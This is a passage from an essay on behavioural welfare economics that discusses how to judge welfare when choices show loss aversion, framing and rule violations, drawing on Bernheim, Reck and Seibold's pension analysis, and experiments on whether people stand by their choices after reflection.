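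Suppose someone prefers mugs to pens but always notices the pens first. In a hurry, they see only a pen and take it, but with more time they take a mug. Because these choices conflict, the mug and the pen are unranked. If they noticed mugs first, they would take a mug every time, and the mug would rank higher. Two populations with identical tastes could therefore get different rankings because their shops arrange the shelves differently.

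In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person multiplies the value of each option by the number of advertisements for it and picks the option with the highest result. If a mug is worth 2 and a pen is worth 1, then with three advertisements for the pen and one for the mug, the pen scores 3 and the mug scores 2. With enough advertising, this person would choose any option, so ranking options only where choices agree produces no ranking. An economist who knew how advertising affected the choices could still work out that the mug is worth twice as much as the pen. Salant and Rubinstein therefore argue for recording how each frame changes choices, as well as which options people sometimes choose.

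### Discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel saw that their rule would be of little use if every conceivable choice counted, so they allowed economists to leave out situations that confuse or manipulate people. Bernheim's 2016 article sets out a stricter, two-step version. The economist first discards choices in which people misunderstood the options or their consequences, a misunderstanding Bernheim calls characterization failure, and then applies the rule to the rest.

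For example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has seen inside both, but misremembers and takes the yellow one because she thinks it contains bananas. Her choice is a mistake if she would take the red box after looking again, but not if she likes pears better than apples anyway. If she opens the box and says she wishes she had chosen apples, her regret is not enough evidence of a mistake, because she may have changed her mind. But if she says she thought there were bananas inside, she has identified a false belief.

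In another of Bernheim's examples, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road, although the nearest traffic comes from the right. They want to cross safely and have misjudged how, so pulling one of them back does not override their values. Looking left works well at home, so the mistake does not show that Americans are worse at crossing roads.

Discarding choices can narrow an unranked band, but the resulting ranking can depend on whose choices are discarded. Suppose European American sellers asked for $5.02 because they wrongly believed a high price would help them bargain. If an economist discards their choices, only the buyers' price remains, and $2.50 ranks above the mug. If instead the buyers offered only $1.78 because of a similar misunderstanding, discarding their choices leaves only the sellers' price, and the mug ranks above $2.50. An economist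 who suspects only the sellers will therefore get the opposite ranking from one who suspects only the buyers, so both groups need the same checks.

The method works well on false beliefs that economists can check. Someone who thinks a coin is due to land tails after several heads will pay less for a bet on heads. Bernheim proposes running the same bet but renaming the coin's sides every round, without telling the person which name belongs to which side. The person then can't connect past results to the current bet, and the economist should keep the choices made this way. Researchers could offer both bets to populations with different ideas about luck. If two groups bet differently on the ordinary coin but alike on the relabelled one, beliefs about runs of luck probably explain the difference.

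The method excludes far fewer choices when people understand the facts and weigh them differently. Bernheim considers a study in which shoppers bought less when the posted prices included tax. A survey showed that the shoppers knew about the tax even when the prices left it out. They might have forgotten it while shopping, or seeing it on the label might have made them think differently about where their money would go. Bernheim concludes that the study did not prove its assumption that shoppers misunderstood the tax.

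By the same standard, people who understand the options are still entitled to refuse B's gamble, to want one particular mug, or to answer the two versions of the disease problem differently. The refinement therefore removes some causes of choice anomalies but leaves much of the dispute about loss aversion, attachment and framing unresolved.

### Whether a test of understanding travels

A population's schooling can affect how many of its choices fail a test of understanding. Bernheim's main example is an experiment on compound interest. One offer is $10 invested for 15 days at 6 per cent a day, compounded daily, and the other is $24 in 15 days. The two pay almost the same amount, because 10 × 1.06¹⁵ = 23.97, but someone who ignores interest on interest will expect the investment to pay only $19. If people who value the two offers differently also fail a quiz on compound interest, Bernheim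 and his co-researchers discard their choices about the investment and keep those about the $24.

In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, the economist Robert Sugden argued that this method is similar to preference purification, which infers what a person would have chosen without supposed reasoning errors and uses that to measure welfare. Bernheim replied in 2021 that the method corrects only mistakes of fact or logic and does not change people's judgements about what matters.

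In a response published the same year, Sugden accepts that ranking options only where choices agree does not require a perfectly rational self hidden inside the person, and that discarding Norma's choice of the wrong box may be unobjectionable. The interest quiz is harder to defend, Sugden argues, because a rate of return and a final payout are two ways of describing the same investment, like two languages. Someone without financial training may value the investment without working out what it will pay. Sugden calls it "rationalistic elitism" to treat that person's choice as a mistake because they don't know the mathematics.

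Bernheim defends the test by saying it assumes only that Norma cares about how much she receives and when. Sugden answers that it is equally true that she cares about the rate. Bernheim has the better case if Norma wants the money to buy something, because she can spend $24 but not a rate. But Sugden is right that failing a quiz does not show what she believed when she chose. It would be better to ask how much she expects to receive. If she says $19, she has a false belief about the offer. If she has no figure in mind, the economist has less reason to discard her choice.

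Bernheim also suggests letting people show which description they need. Someone who knows only the rate might pay to learn the final sum, while someone who knows the final sum might pay nothing to learn the rate. This method would allow for a population that finds rates more familiar than sums. It would miss people who are confidently wrong, since someone who feels sure of receiving $19 has no reason to pay to learn the final sum.

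People can also fail a quiz for reasons unrelated to their choice. Suppose 20 per cent of people in both A and B misunderstand an investment, but a badly translated question makes another 30 per cent fail in B. An economist would then discard the choices of 20 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B, and most of those discarded in B would be sound. If the economist also observes what these people choose after a clear explanation, the error does little harm, because those who had understood will probably choose the same again. If the economist instead substitutes the choices of people who passed, better-educated people will in effect choose for everyone else.

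Passing a quiz does not guarantee better choices either. In the compound interest experiment, the lesson improved people's understanding, so an official who compared only quiz scores before and after would have called it a success. People also valued the investments more highly, which should have helped those who had undervalued them. But they were responding to the lesson's motivational parts rather than its explanations, so they raised their valuations indiscriminately and were no better off overall.

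### Errors that a quiz can miss

People can understand every fact about a choice and still fail to pick the option that best serves their aims. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the broader term "improvable". A choice is improvable if someone who had the same information, fully knew the chooser's aims and could always find the best option would choose differently. An improvable choice is not necessarily a mistake, because a shortcut may save enough effort to be worth taking.

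Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting such choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They tested whether people understood the options, asked how confident they were in their choices, and used Oprea's method of looking for the same pattern in a similar task without risk, where the researchers knew the best answer.

Tests of understanding did not explain why people avoid risk even when the stakes are small. But in the tasks without risk, the tests missed a substantial share of clearly improvable choices, so they may have missed some in the risky tasks too. Failing such a test can be a reason to discard a choice, but a member of B who passes could still be choosing badly by their own aims.

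The other two methods gave conflicting results. Matching patterns suggested that avoiding small risks is improvable, while low confidence suggested that taking them is improvable. People often reported low confidence because they did not know how a gamble would turn out or because they found the options almost equally good, and neither reason means the choice was bad. Confidence would be even harder to compare between two populations if one were more willing to admit doubt.

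Bernheim and colleagues also found a problem with relying on matching patterns, which weakens Oprea's conclusion about loss aversion. Some people mistook the tasks without risk for risky ones and treated them like gambles. When the researchers made the absence of risk clearer, or looked only at people who had understood it, the tendency to avoid small risks remained strong in the gambles but became much weaker in the tasks without risk. If people in one country found such tasks more confusing than people in another did, their caution about gambles would look more like an error, even if both populations felt the same about risk.

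## Calculating welfare under both readings of loss aversion

A member of population B can pass a test of understanding and still refuse an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, so an official cannot learn from the test whether refusing is good for that person. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) leave open whether loss aversion is an error or a genuine preference, and calculate a policy's effect on welfare under each reading. If the policy does good under both, an official can adopt it without deciding which is correct.

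### Giving the feeling a weight

In a working paper of the same title, Reck and Seibold (2023) divide the motives behind a choice into two parts. Intrinsic utility is the value of the outcome itself, such as what a person can buy with the money. The reference-dependent part, v, is the extra satisfaction or pain of comparing that outcome with a starting point. Both parts influence what people choose, but the evaluator decides how much of v counts towards welfare:

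welfare = intrinsic utility + π × v

If the normative weight π is 1, the feeling counts fully and people are already choosing what is best for them. If π is 0, only intrinsic utility counts, and people err by that standard whenever v changes their choice.

The published model allows only these two values, but in an earlier version Reck and Seibold (2021) note that their formulas also work for values in between. A π of 0.4 could mean that losing hurts 40 per cent as much as people's choices imply. People's behaviour does not depend on π, so a policy's effect on welfare changes linearly as π rises from 0 to 1. A policy that raises welfare at both 0 and 1 therefore raises it at every value in between.

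Their symbol for loss aversion, Λ, measures only the additional weight on losses. If a gain of 1 counts as 1, then Λ = λ − 1, where λ is the symbol used here, so a person without loss aversion has a Λ of 0.

In the supplemental appendix, Reck and Seibold connect their method to Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation. Suppose economists could observe people's choices both with and without the reference-dependent feeling. If both sets of choices count, the relation ranks one option above another only when the first is better at both π = 0 and π = 1. Calculating welfare with π also gives the size of the gain or loss under each reading and the value of π at which the ranking changes.

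### Direct and behavioural effects

A policy that moves the starting point can affect welfare in two ways. The direct effect is the change in how people feel about an outcome they would have had anyway. The behavioural effect comes from people choosing differently. For a small rise in the reference point r, Reck and Seibold write the total as

change in welfare = π × vᵣ − (1 − π) × vₓ × xᵣ.

Here x is the amount of the good a person chooses, vᵣ is the change in the feeling when r rises, vₓ is the change in the feeling when x rises, and xᵣ is the change in x when r rises. The first term is the direct effect, which disappears if the feeling does not count towards welfare. The second is the behavioural effect, which disappears if the feeling counts fully, because people have then already balanced everything that matters to them and a small move away from the best choice barely lowers their welfare.

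The formula does not apply to people who choose exactly the reference point, because the feeling of loss changes abruptly there. Suppose a country sets the normal retirement age at 65, and workers feel any work after that age as a loss of leisure. One worker would work another year for the wages if not for that feeling, but retires at 65 to avoid it. If the normal age rises to 66, the extra year no longer feels like a loss, so the worker works it and is better off. Both readings give the same gain, because the worker feels no loss before or after the change.

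Another worker would retire at 67 with or without the change. For this worker, 67 is now one year past the normal retirement age instead of two, so the felt loss is smaller. This reduction counts as a benefit only if π is above 0.

Paying people more to work past 65, by contrast, does not change the normal retirement age but leads them to work more years that they feel as a loss. If this feeling is an error, they had been retiring too early and the payment corrects that. If the feeling counts toward their welfare, most of their extra pay compensates them for the loss.

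### Retirement in Germany

Seibold (2021), in *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior*, examined 644 points at which German pension rules change the reward for working longer, and found that money alone could not explain when people retired. Reck and Seibold use the same administrative records, which cover everyone who claimed a German public pension between 1992 and 2014. They concentrate on people born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. These workers were about 30 times as likely to retire in the month they reached that age as the smooth pattern around it would predict, even though the pension bonus for waiting rises at exactly that point. From this spike in retirements, Reck and Seibold estimate that each month of work after the normal age feels like losing an extra 46 per cent of a month's gross wage.

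They then simulate two reforms, each of which makes the average worker retire 4.5 months later. One raises the normal retirement age to 66. The other raises the pension bonus for working past 65 from 6 to 10.44 per cent a year. The table gives the effects in euros per worker.

| Effect | Normal age of 66 | Larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Public finances | +6,358 | −1,741 |
| Workers' consumption | +4,230 | +12,147 |
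| Ordinary burden of extra work | −2,950 | −2,187 |
| **Total if π = 0** | **+7,638** | **+8,219** |
| Extra burden because work feels like a loss | −6,835 | −8,743 |
| Relief from a later normal age | +7,946 | 0 |
| **Total if π = 1** | **+8,749** | **−523** |

Raising the normal age does good under both readings, while the larger bonus does good only if the feeling of loss is an error. A short calculation with figures from the appendix shows why the two totals for the normal age are so close. About 45.6 per cent of workers retire exactly at 65. An extra month of work is worth between nothing and 46 per cent of a month's wage to them, or 23 per cent on average, and brings the public purse another 27.3 per cent. With an average wage of €2,401, a year's delay is worth

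12 × (0.23 + 0.273) × 2,401 × 0.456 ≈ €6,600 per worker,

whatever the value of π. The 15.4 per cent who retire later feel a smaller loss, which adds

12 × 0.461 × 2,401 × 0.154 ≈ €2,000

if π is 1. The readings disagree only about this smaller group. In a country where more people worked past the normal age, the choice of π would matter more to the size of the benefit.

The two readings disagree less about the bonus than the opposite signs suggest. If we interpolate linearly between the two totals, the larger bonus raises welfare for any π below about 0.94, but it is the better of the two reforms only if π is below about 0.06. Reck and Seibold find that the best bonus would be 20.4 per cent if π is 0 and 7.8 per cent if π is 1. Both are above the actual 6 per cent, so both readings support a small increase.

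These totals add workers' gains to the government's, treating a euro as worth the same to both. In practice, raising the normal age usually also cuts the pensions of people who retire before it. When the simulation includes that cut, the totals stay the same, but workers lose an average of €2,379 if π is 0 and €1,268 if π is 1, while public finances gain €10,017. A worker could reasonably oppose the reform under either reading unless some of the public gain came back to workers.

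The result also depends on what people experience as a loss. Some may judge their income against what they would have at the normal age, and work longer to avoid falling short of it. Raising the normal age makes their shortfall larger. The German data suggest that this motive is weaker. The number of retirements drops sharply just above 65, as it would if people who might have worked longer had stopped at 65 instead. Reck and Seibold's preferred estimate is that 13 per cent of the concentration at 65 comes from people who would otherwise have retired earlier. On that estimate, the reform still adds €7,630 if π is 0, but only €2,713 if π is 1. If the share were above 18 per cent, the reform would do harm at π = 1.

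Reck and Seibold warn against assuming that other pension systems work the same way, since the relative strength of the two motives may depend on how a system's rules are explained. The same loss aversion could make workers in one country retire too early and workers in another retire too late. So an official who agreed with a foreign colleague about π could still be wrong to copy the colleague's reform.

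### The gamble in A and B

The retirement model contains no uncertainty, and in slides about the article Reck and Seibold (2025) list welfare under uncertainty as an open question. Applying π to the gamble is therefore an illustration and not one of their results. In money alone, the gamble is worth 25. Loss aversion adds an extra weight of λ − 1 to the possible loss, of which the evaluator counts the share π:

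welfare = 25 − 50π(λ − 1)

With π = 1 this becomes 75 − 50λ, the value that guides people's choices.

| π | A (λ = 1.3) | B (λ = 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25 | +25 |
| 0.25 | +21.25 | +12.5 |
| 0.5 | +17.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +13.75 | −12.5 |
| 1 | +10 | −25 |

In A the gamble makes people better off at every value of π, so an official who wants to replace a fixed benefit with one that pays 150 more or 100 less need not decide whether loss aversion is an error. In B the change helps people if π is below 0.5 and harms them if it is above 0.5, so two officials with the same evidence but different values might disagree about it, though they would agree about A.

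The value judgement about π makes no difference in A only because the prize is large enough. With a prize of 120, welfare is 10 − 50π(λ − 1), which is negative when π exceeds about 0.67 in A and 0.2 in B. Members of A would refuse that gamble, and an official who set π at 0 would override their choice as well as that of members of B.

The judgement would usually matter for real students. L'Haridon and Vieider's estimates imply that typical German men need a gain of 165 to risk losing 100, and typical British men need 226. If loss aversion explains all of that caution, the gamble with a prize of 150 stops being good once π reaches about 0.77 for the Germans and about 0.40 for the British. The judgement would matter much less for the general public in the United States, whose median λ is close to 1.

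Many Americans, by contrast, accept bets that lose money on average. For someone with a λ of 0.7, Chapman and colleagues' bet, an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, has a welfare value of −1 + 1.8π, so it is good for them only if π is above about 0.56. An official who treats every departure from λ = 1 as an error would have to stop these people from gambling and push members of B to gamble more.

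The exact turning point depends on an assumption that cannot be tested by observing choices. Reck and Seibold point out that people who undervalue gains can behave like people who give extra weight to losses. Suppose members of B count losses at face value but gains at half. They would accept and refuse the same gambles as before, but the welfare value of this gamble would be 25 − 37.5π, which turns negative at 0.67 instead of 0.5. Its signs at π = 0 and π = 1 would stay the same. Conclusions that hold at both ends are therefore safer than those that depend on a precise value in between.

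An official might avoid the disagreement in B by changing the starting point, as the pension reform does. Suppose everyone now receives 1,000 and the new benefit would pay 1,150 or 900. If people came to see 900 as the guaranteed amount and anything above it as a gain, nobody would feel a loss, and the new benefit would be worth 25 more than the old one in both populations at every π. If B's starting point fell only halfway, to 950, the change would be worth 25 − 25π in B, which is never negative.

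This works only if the starting point moves in people's minds. People who have lived on 1,000 for years may feel the cut to 900 however the government describes it. Reck and Seibold doubt that workers would accept 80 as a normal age to retire, and their appendix shows that the benefit of changing the official reference point depends on how far each person's reference point moves with it. Populations that adapt at different speeds could therefore gain different amounts from the same announcement.

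### Defaults

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Many people keep a default that suits them badly, as if switching were a heavy burden. An evaluator has to decide how much of that apparent burden is real, such as time spent on forms, and how much reflects errors, such as procrastination. Goldin and Reck analysed this problem in 2022, using π for the share of the apparent burden that counts in the welfare calculation.

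They considered "penalty defaults", which are so unattractive that they push people into making a choice. As Reck and Seibold summarise the result, such defaults are the best policy if π is 0 and the worst if π is 1. Everyone ends up with an option they chose but has to bear the cost of choosing.

In a hypothetical example, an employer has 100 workers and two pension plans. The first plan is better by 100 for 60 of the workers, and the second is better by 100 for the other 40. All behave as if switching costs 150, so they stay in whichever plan is the default. If the default is the first plan, the 40 workers who would do better in the second lose 100 each, or 4,000 in total. If the employer uses a penalty default, everyone switches to the right plan, at a total cost of 100 × 150π = 15,000π. The penalty default is better only if π is below about 0.27.

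In a workforce that behaves as if switching costs 20, the 40 workers would leave the first plan on their own. The total cost would be 800π under the ordinary default and 2,000π under the penalty default, so the ordinary default would be at least as good at every π. As with the gamble, the value judgement affects the decision only in the population with the stronger anomaly.

Penalty defaults also point to a weakness in the argument for moving reference points, which assumes that each further unit of loss feels as bad as the one before. If people care less about extra losses when they are already far behind, an impossibly high target might make them stop chasing it and choose sensibly. That would help them if π is 0 but leave them miserable if π is 1. The two readings would then no longer agree about which way to move the target. Reck and Seibold say there is little evidence that people become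 less sensitive to losses in this way when no risk is involved, but gambles may be different.

### One π or several

Using one π for everyone seems impartial, but it involves an assumption about the populations. The weight that losses receive in the welfare calculation is

1 + π(λ − 1).

With π = 0.5, this weight is 1.15 in A and 1.5 in B. An evaluator who uses the same π for both assumes that losses really are worse for people in B and that the same share of the extra weight is real in each place.

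Losses might also be equally bad for both populations, with people in B overestimating how bad they will be. If the true weight is 1.3 everywhere, π is 1 in A and 0.3 in B, and the gamble is worth +10 to both. People in B would then be making an error by their own aims when they refuse the gamble, if they refuse because of how they expect a loss to feel. Alternatively, people in B might face shame or lasting hardship after a loss and correctly judge how bad it will be, while people in A care about losses mainly out of habit. Then π would be 1 in B and close to 0 in A, and the choices of both populations would be good for them.

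Reck and Seibold (2021) use one π for losses of leisure and losses of income, and say they find it hard to imagine why one should count and the other not. Using one π is a reasonable starting point for a single person, although someone might accurately predict the pain of losing money but not the pain of losing free time. Using the same π for two populations is harder to justify, because their members may have had very different experience of these losses.

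Using a single π can also cause harm when one policy covers both populations. If A and B are the same size, the new benefit is worth an average of 25 − 32.5π per person, which is positive when π is below about 0.77. At a π of 0.7, people in A gain 14.5 each and people in B lose 10 each, so the average is positive even though B is worse off by the official's own standard. Averaging across the two populations also assumes that a unit of money is worth the same in both. Reck and Seibold make that assumption for people with different reference points and leave questions of distribution to later work.

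Evidence about how much losses hurt could narrow the range of π. It need not be very precise, because the gamble is bad for people in B only if losses really weigh more than 1.5 times as much as gains. Reck and Seibold (2021) cite some psychological research suggesting that people overestimate the pain of losing and some suggesting that they don't. They also argue that such research cannot determine π by itself, since an evaluator who knows exactly how much a loss hurts must still decide whether people ought to let fear and regret guide their choices.

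Letting π differ between populations is also risky, because an official could set it at 1 for familiar people and 0 for foreigners, and so present a prejudice as a calculation. To prevent this, the official can ask for the same evidence in both places before using any value other than 1. Where that evidence is missing, a policy that does good at both ends of the range is safer, and making the new benefit voluntary would let members of B keep the old one.

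## Whether people stand by the choice and whether losses hurt as expected

The normative weight π, the share of the feeling of loss that counts as real welfare, would be easier to defend if it came from the people concerned instead of an official. People can judge their own choices in two ways. Someone in population B who refuses an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 can reconsider the refusal alongside their other choices, and keep it or change it. They can also lose 100 and find out whether it hurts as much as they expected. Researchers have run experiments on both, but the main experiments on reflection involve no losses, so they bear on loss aversion only indirectly.

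### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) say that someone who breaks a rule of rational choice has made a mistake if they would not stand by the violation after understanding what the rule and their choices imply. They looked for such mistakes among 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw several rules, drawn as patterns of coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to make the choices themselves. For example, someone who had transitivity applied and picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C.

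Next, participants chose between gambles similar to ones that had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments. Finally, they saw each rule they had asked for alongside their choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine what they earned.

Between 82 and 90 per cent of participants asked for each of the six rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as getting C instead of A after picking A over B and B over C, because people might agree to any rule an experimenter shows them. Only about one in ten accepted these opposites. Yet asking for a rule did not help people follow it. Participants who had asked for a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

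The table shows what people did about the violations, in per cent. The last column covers people who had asked for the opposite rule and then broken it.

| Rule | Violations | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both | Changed gambles to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you did not pick should not change your pick | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 | 14 |
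| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| Consistency: pick the same way when the same pair returns | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 | 43 |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both gambles share should not change your pick | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 | 25 |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble should not change your pick | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 | 24 |
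| Dominance: pick the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 | 44 |
| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 | 20 |

When people resolved a conflict between their gambles and a rule by changing one or the other, they kept the rule 79 per cent of the time. They kept the opposite rules only 36 per cent of the time, so they were not simply following whatever rule they were shown. The conflicts they left unresolved are harder to interpret, because people got tired. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

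The average also covers rules with very different results. Of the 468 violations, 194 were of dominance, and people seldom corrected these, although dominance was the rule they had most often asked for. In a follow-up with 500 Americans online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence alone. When participants' gambles violated the rule, they changed them to fit it 31 per cent of the time, and the rate was the same for the opposite rule. So for independence, the online data provide no evidence that people were correcting mistakes rather than going along with a rule they had already ticked.

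Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the Ohio data in *Reconsidering mistakes*, giving each person equal weight and accounting for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other. Participants still corrected violations of the standard rules more often than violations of the opposite rules. But when each rule was analysed separately, the difference was clear only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The result for consistency means little because very few people asked for the opposite rule, leaving only seven violations of it to compare.

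In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. Among people who had asked for the rule and broken it, the average person corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The equivalent figures in Ohio were 71 and 17 per cent. The effect is therefore real for this rule but much smaller outside the laboratory. Of the online participants, 78 per cent asked for the rule and 51 per cent asked for its opposite, so at least 29 per cent asked for both. Those people either misunderstood the rules or agreed to whatever they saw.

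Bayle and colleagues suggest two reasons why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the rule, or they may find it too complicated to notice that they have broken it. For welfare, only the first is a reason to respect the choice, because people who don't see the conflict haven't decided between the rule and their choice. Researchers could separate the two by asking participants what the rule would have required, and then counting only the judgments of those who answer correctly.

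### Giving people a reason to break the rule

A rule looks more attractive beside its absurd opposite than beside a good argument against it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore removed the opposite rules and displayed the gambles in a way that shows why someone might break a rule. One of their choices looked like this:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
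|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options pay €30 with a 20 per cent chance. Option 1 pays €9 with a 42 per cent chance and option 2 pays €9 with a 38 per cent chance, so dominance requires choosing option 1. But someone who takes option 1 may end up with nothing and see that option 2 would have paid €30. The worst that can happen with option 2 is to get €9 when option 1 would have paid €30, a difference of €21.

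On average, a person misses out on €7.62 by taking option 1 and €7.98 by taking option 2, so option 1 still has the lower average regret. Option 2 makes sense for someone who minds one large disappointment more than several small ones. This feeling resembles loss aversion because both depend on comparing an outcome with something else, here what the other option would have paid.

In the main part of the experiment, 237 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Bonn, went through the same three stages as the participants in Ohio, with four rules and payoffs from €0 to €60. At the end, they reviewed all the choices a rule applied to as a group, including those that followed it. A smaller share wanted the rules than in Ohio, with 83 per cent asking for dominance, 68 for transitivity, 54 for consistency and 40 for branch independence.

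Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up wanting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ends up neither wanting it nor following it. Of the 240 clear cases, 70 per cent were intentional. The intentional share was 45 per cent for dominance and 91 per cent for branch independence. Among participants, 23 per cent broke at least one rule and did so only intentionally, 11 per cent did so only by mistake, and 11 per cent never broke any. More than half fit none of these groups.

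When a person breaks a rule and then changes nothing, the classification counts the violation as intentional if they had not asked for the rule and as unclear if they had. Someone who clicks through the last stage without thinking can therefore add to the count of intentional violations but never to the count of mistakes.

The percentages that Herweg and colleagues report imply 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes, but the person changed their mind about the rule in only 49 of the 167. If we count only cases where people changed something, corrections outnumber rejections of the rule by 73 to 49. That count is biased the other way, toward mistakes, because people who are happy with their choices have nothing to change. The experiment still shows that many people, once they see a reason to break a rule, don't regard breaking it as a mistake.

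The results also depend on who gets a chance to revise. In Ohio, only people who had asked for a rule could revise their violations of it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data the same way, the intentional share of violations fell to 13 per cent for dominance, 43 for transitivity, 45 for consistency and 63 for branch independence. Much of the disagreement between the Ohio and Bonn results comes from whether researchers count people who never wanted the rule. Those people's violations can't be mistakes by their own standard, unless they turned the rule down only because they didn't understand it or preferred to decide for themselves.

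The effect of arguments is clearest in an experiment at the University of Osnabrück in Germany, published in 2024. It concerned the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore any event in which both options give the same result. The economist Maurice Allais argued in the 1950s that a reasonable person might break it. Each of the 147 participants made two choices that together either followed or broke the principle, read an argument for doing the opposite, and then chose again for real money.

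At first, 60 people broke the principle and 87 followed it. After reading an argument for following it, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. After reading Allais's defence of breaking it, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it, 31 of them in the way Allais had defended. The number of people breaking the principle therefore went from 60 to 61. If the experimenters had offered only the argument for following it, violations would have fallen from 60 to 28, and they might have concluded that about half of the original violations were mistakes.

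The argument for the principle persuaded 53 per cent of its readers and Allais's defence persuaded 36 per cent, so people did not simply follow whatever they read. In a related experiment, people switched about as often when they read both arguments as when they read only the opposing one. Still, when both sides have a plausible argument, a person's reconsidered choice can depend on which one they read. An official who wanted a verdict in favour of the principle could get one by leaving out Allais's defence.

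### What reflection shows about losses and wording

Participants could not lose money in any of these gambles. The prizes ranged from $0 to $30 in Ohio and from €0 to €60 in Bonn, and the choices in Osnabrück were also between prizes. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that people would reject their own loss aversion.

Loss aversion doesn't necessarily break the rules either, because someone whose starting point never moves can satisfy all six and still have a λ of 2.0. Only some experiments on reflection vary the starting point.

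*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) comes closest to testing whether people stand by such choices. It asked 596 students at Cornell University in New York to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with each outcome stated as a yearly income from age 65. The students saw the same investments in several formats. Later they saw pairs of their own answers side by side, said whether it made sense to answer alike or differently, and could change either answer. Two to four weeks afterwards, 237 of them repeated the whole exercise.

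The returning students changed 46 per cent of conflicting pairs but only 2 per cent of pairs that already agreed, so the invitation to reconsider did not by itself make people change their answers. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and circular choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment at age 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down a guaranteed income. These conflicts occurred in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. The guaranteed income is a plausible reference point for judging later results, so these students may have been standing by a form of reference dependence. But Benjamin and colleagues worked out that, in a simple model of this kind, giving up the guaranteed income should make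 people take more risk. In the data, about as many students took less risk as took more. Either students' reference points moved in different ways, or something else made these conflicts persist.

The students' explanations also give reason to doubt that every revision was a correction. When students changed an answer, they said 46 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38 per cent of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Those who said their wishes had changed may have been right about them both times. When students kept conflicting answers, they said 57 per cent of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify the conflict, and a quarter of the time that the options were equally good.

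Becoming consistent did not bring the students much closer to a settled view. The share of their choices that were the same in both sessions rose from 68 per cent before they reconsidered to 72 per cent afterwards. That increase was statistically significant, but small compared with the drop of almost two-thirds in conflicts. A student can resolve the same conflict one way in the first session and the other way in the second, in which case an official who treated the reconsidered answers as the student's real wishes would reach a different conclusion each time.

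Benjamin and colleagues review two earlier papers on framing effects that used problems about lives saved and lives lost. In one, asking people to write down their reasons before choosing removed the difference in choices between the two wordings. In the other, it reduced the difference in all three experiments without removing it. Writing down reasons also makes people worse at some tasks, so this does not prove that the new choices are better.

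Thinking before answering therefore seems to make wording matter less. After answering, fewer people than one might expect reject the wording's influence, as McKenzie and colleagues found with the disease problem.

A direct test for loss aversion would start with a member of B who refuses an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, but accepts an even chance of ending with 1,150 or 900 instead of a certain 1,000. The experimenter would explain that these are the same choice and let the person revise either answer. Someone who then accepts both has decided not to give the loss extra weight, at least here, while someone who refuses both has decided that falling from 1,000 to 900 matters however it is described. Both people are now consistent, so an official cannot use consistency to judge which weighting is right, but can use the person's own answer. If the person still answers the two differently,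 the experimenter should ask why before counting this as either confusion or a considered view.

Oprea found that people undervalue complicated options even when no loss is possible. If that is right, much apparent loss aversion would be a mistake, whatever people said on reflection. The finding is now in dispute. In 2025, Banki and colleagues noted that about three-quarters of Oprea's subjects had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly. Among the rest, the typical subject valued the riskless versions close to their true worth and still showed the usual patterns with real gambles. Oprea replied that the average valuations in this group remained distorted, but a few extreme answers can move an average a long way. Restricting the data to people who answered every question correctly also probably skews the sample toward those who are better at arithmetic and so less likely to misvalue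 anything. Bernheim and colleagues found that some people mistook riskless tasks for gambles, which supports the critics. Complexity probably explains some refusals of B's gamble, but it is no longer safe to assume that it explains most of them.

### Predicted and felt losses

A person can stand by a choice after careful thought and still be wrong about how the result will feel. A test about odds and payoffs, such as Bernheim's test for misunderstanding, would not detect this false belief unless it also covered feelings.

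In "Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error" (2006), Deborah Kermer and three other psychologists reported evidence that people overestimate how much losses will hurt. In one of their experiments, people received $5 and could win another $5 or lose $3 on a coin toss. Some predicted how they would feel, and people who went through with the toss reported how they felt. People expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but actual losses hurt less than predicted. The psychologists found that people underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it.

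This is a reason to set π below 1 for small gambles, but it doesn't show how far below. The experimenters supplied the money and the loss had no consequences, whereas a family that loses 100 of its rent money can't get over it by thinking about something else.

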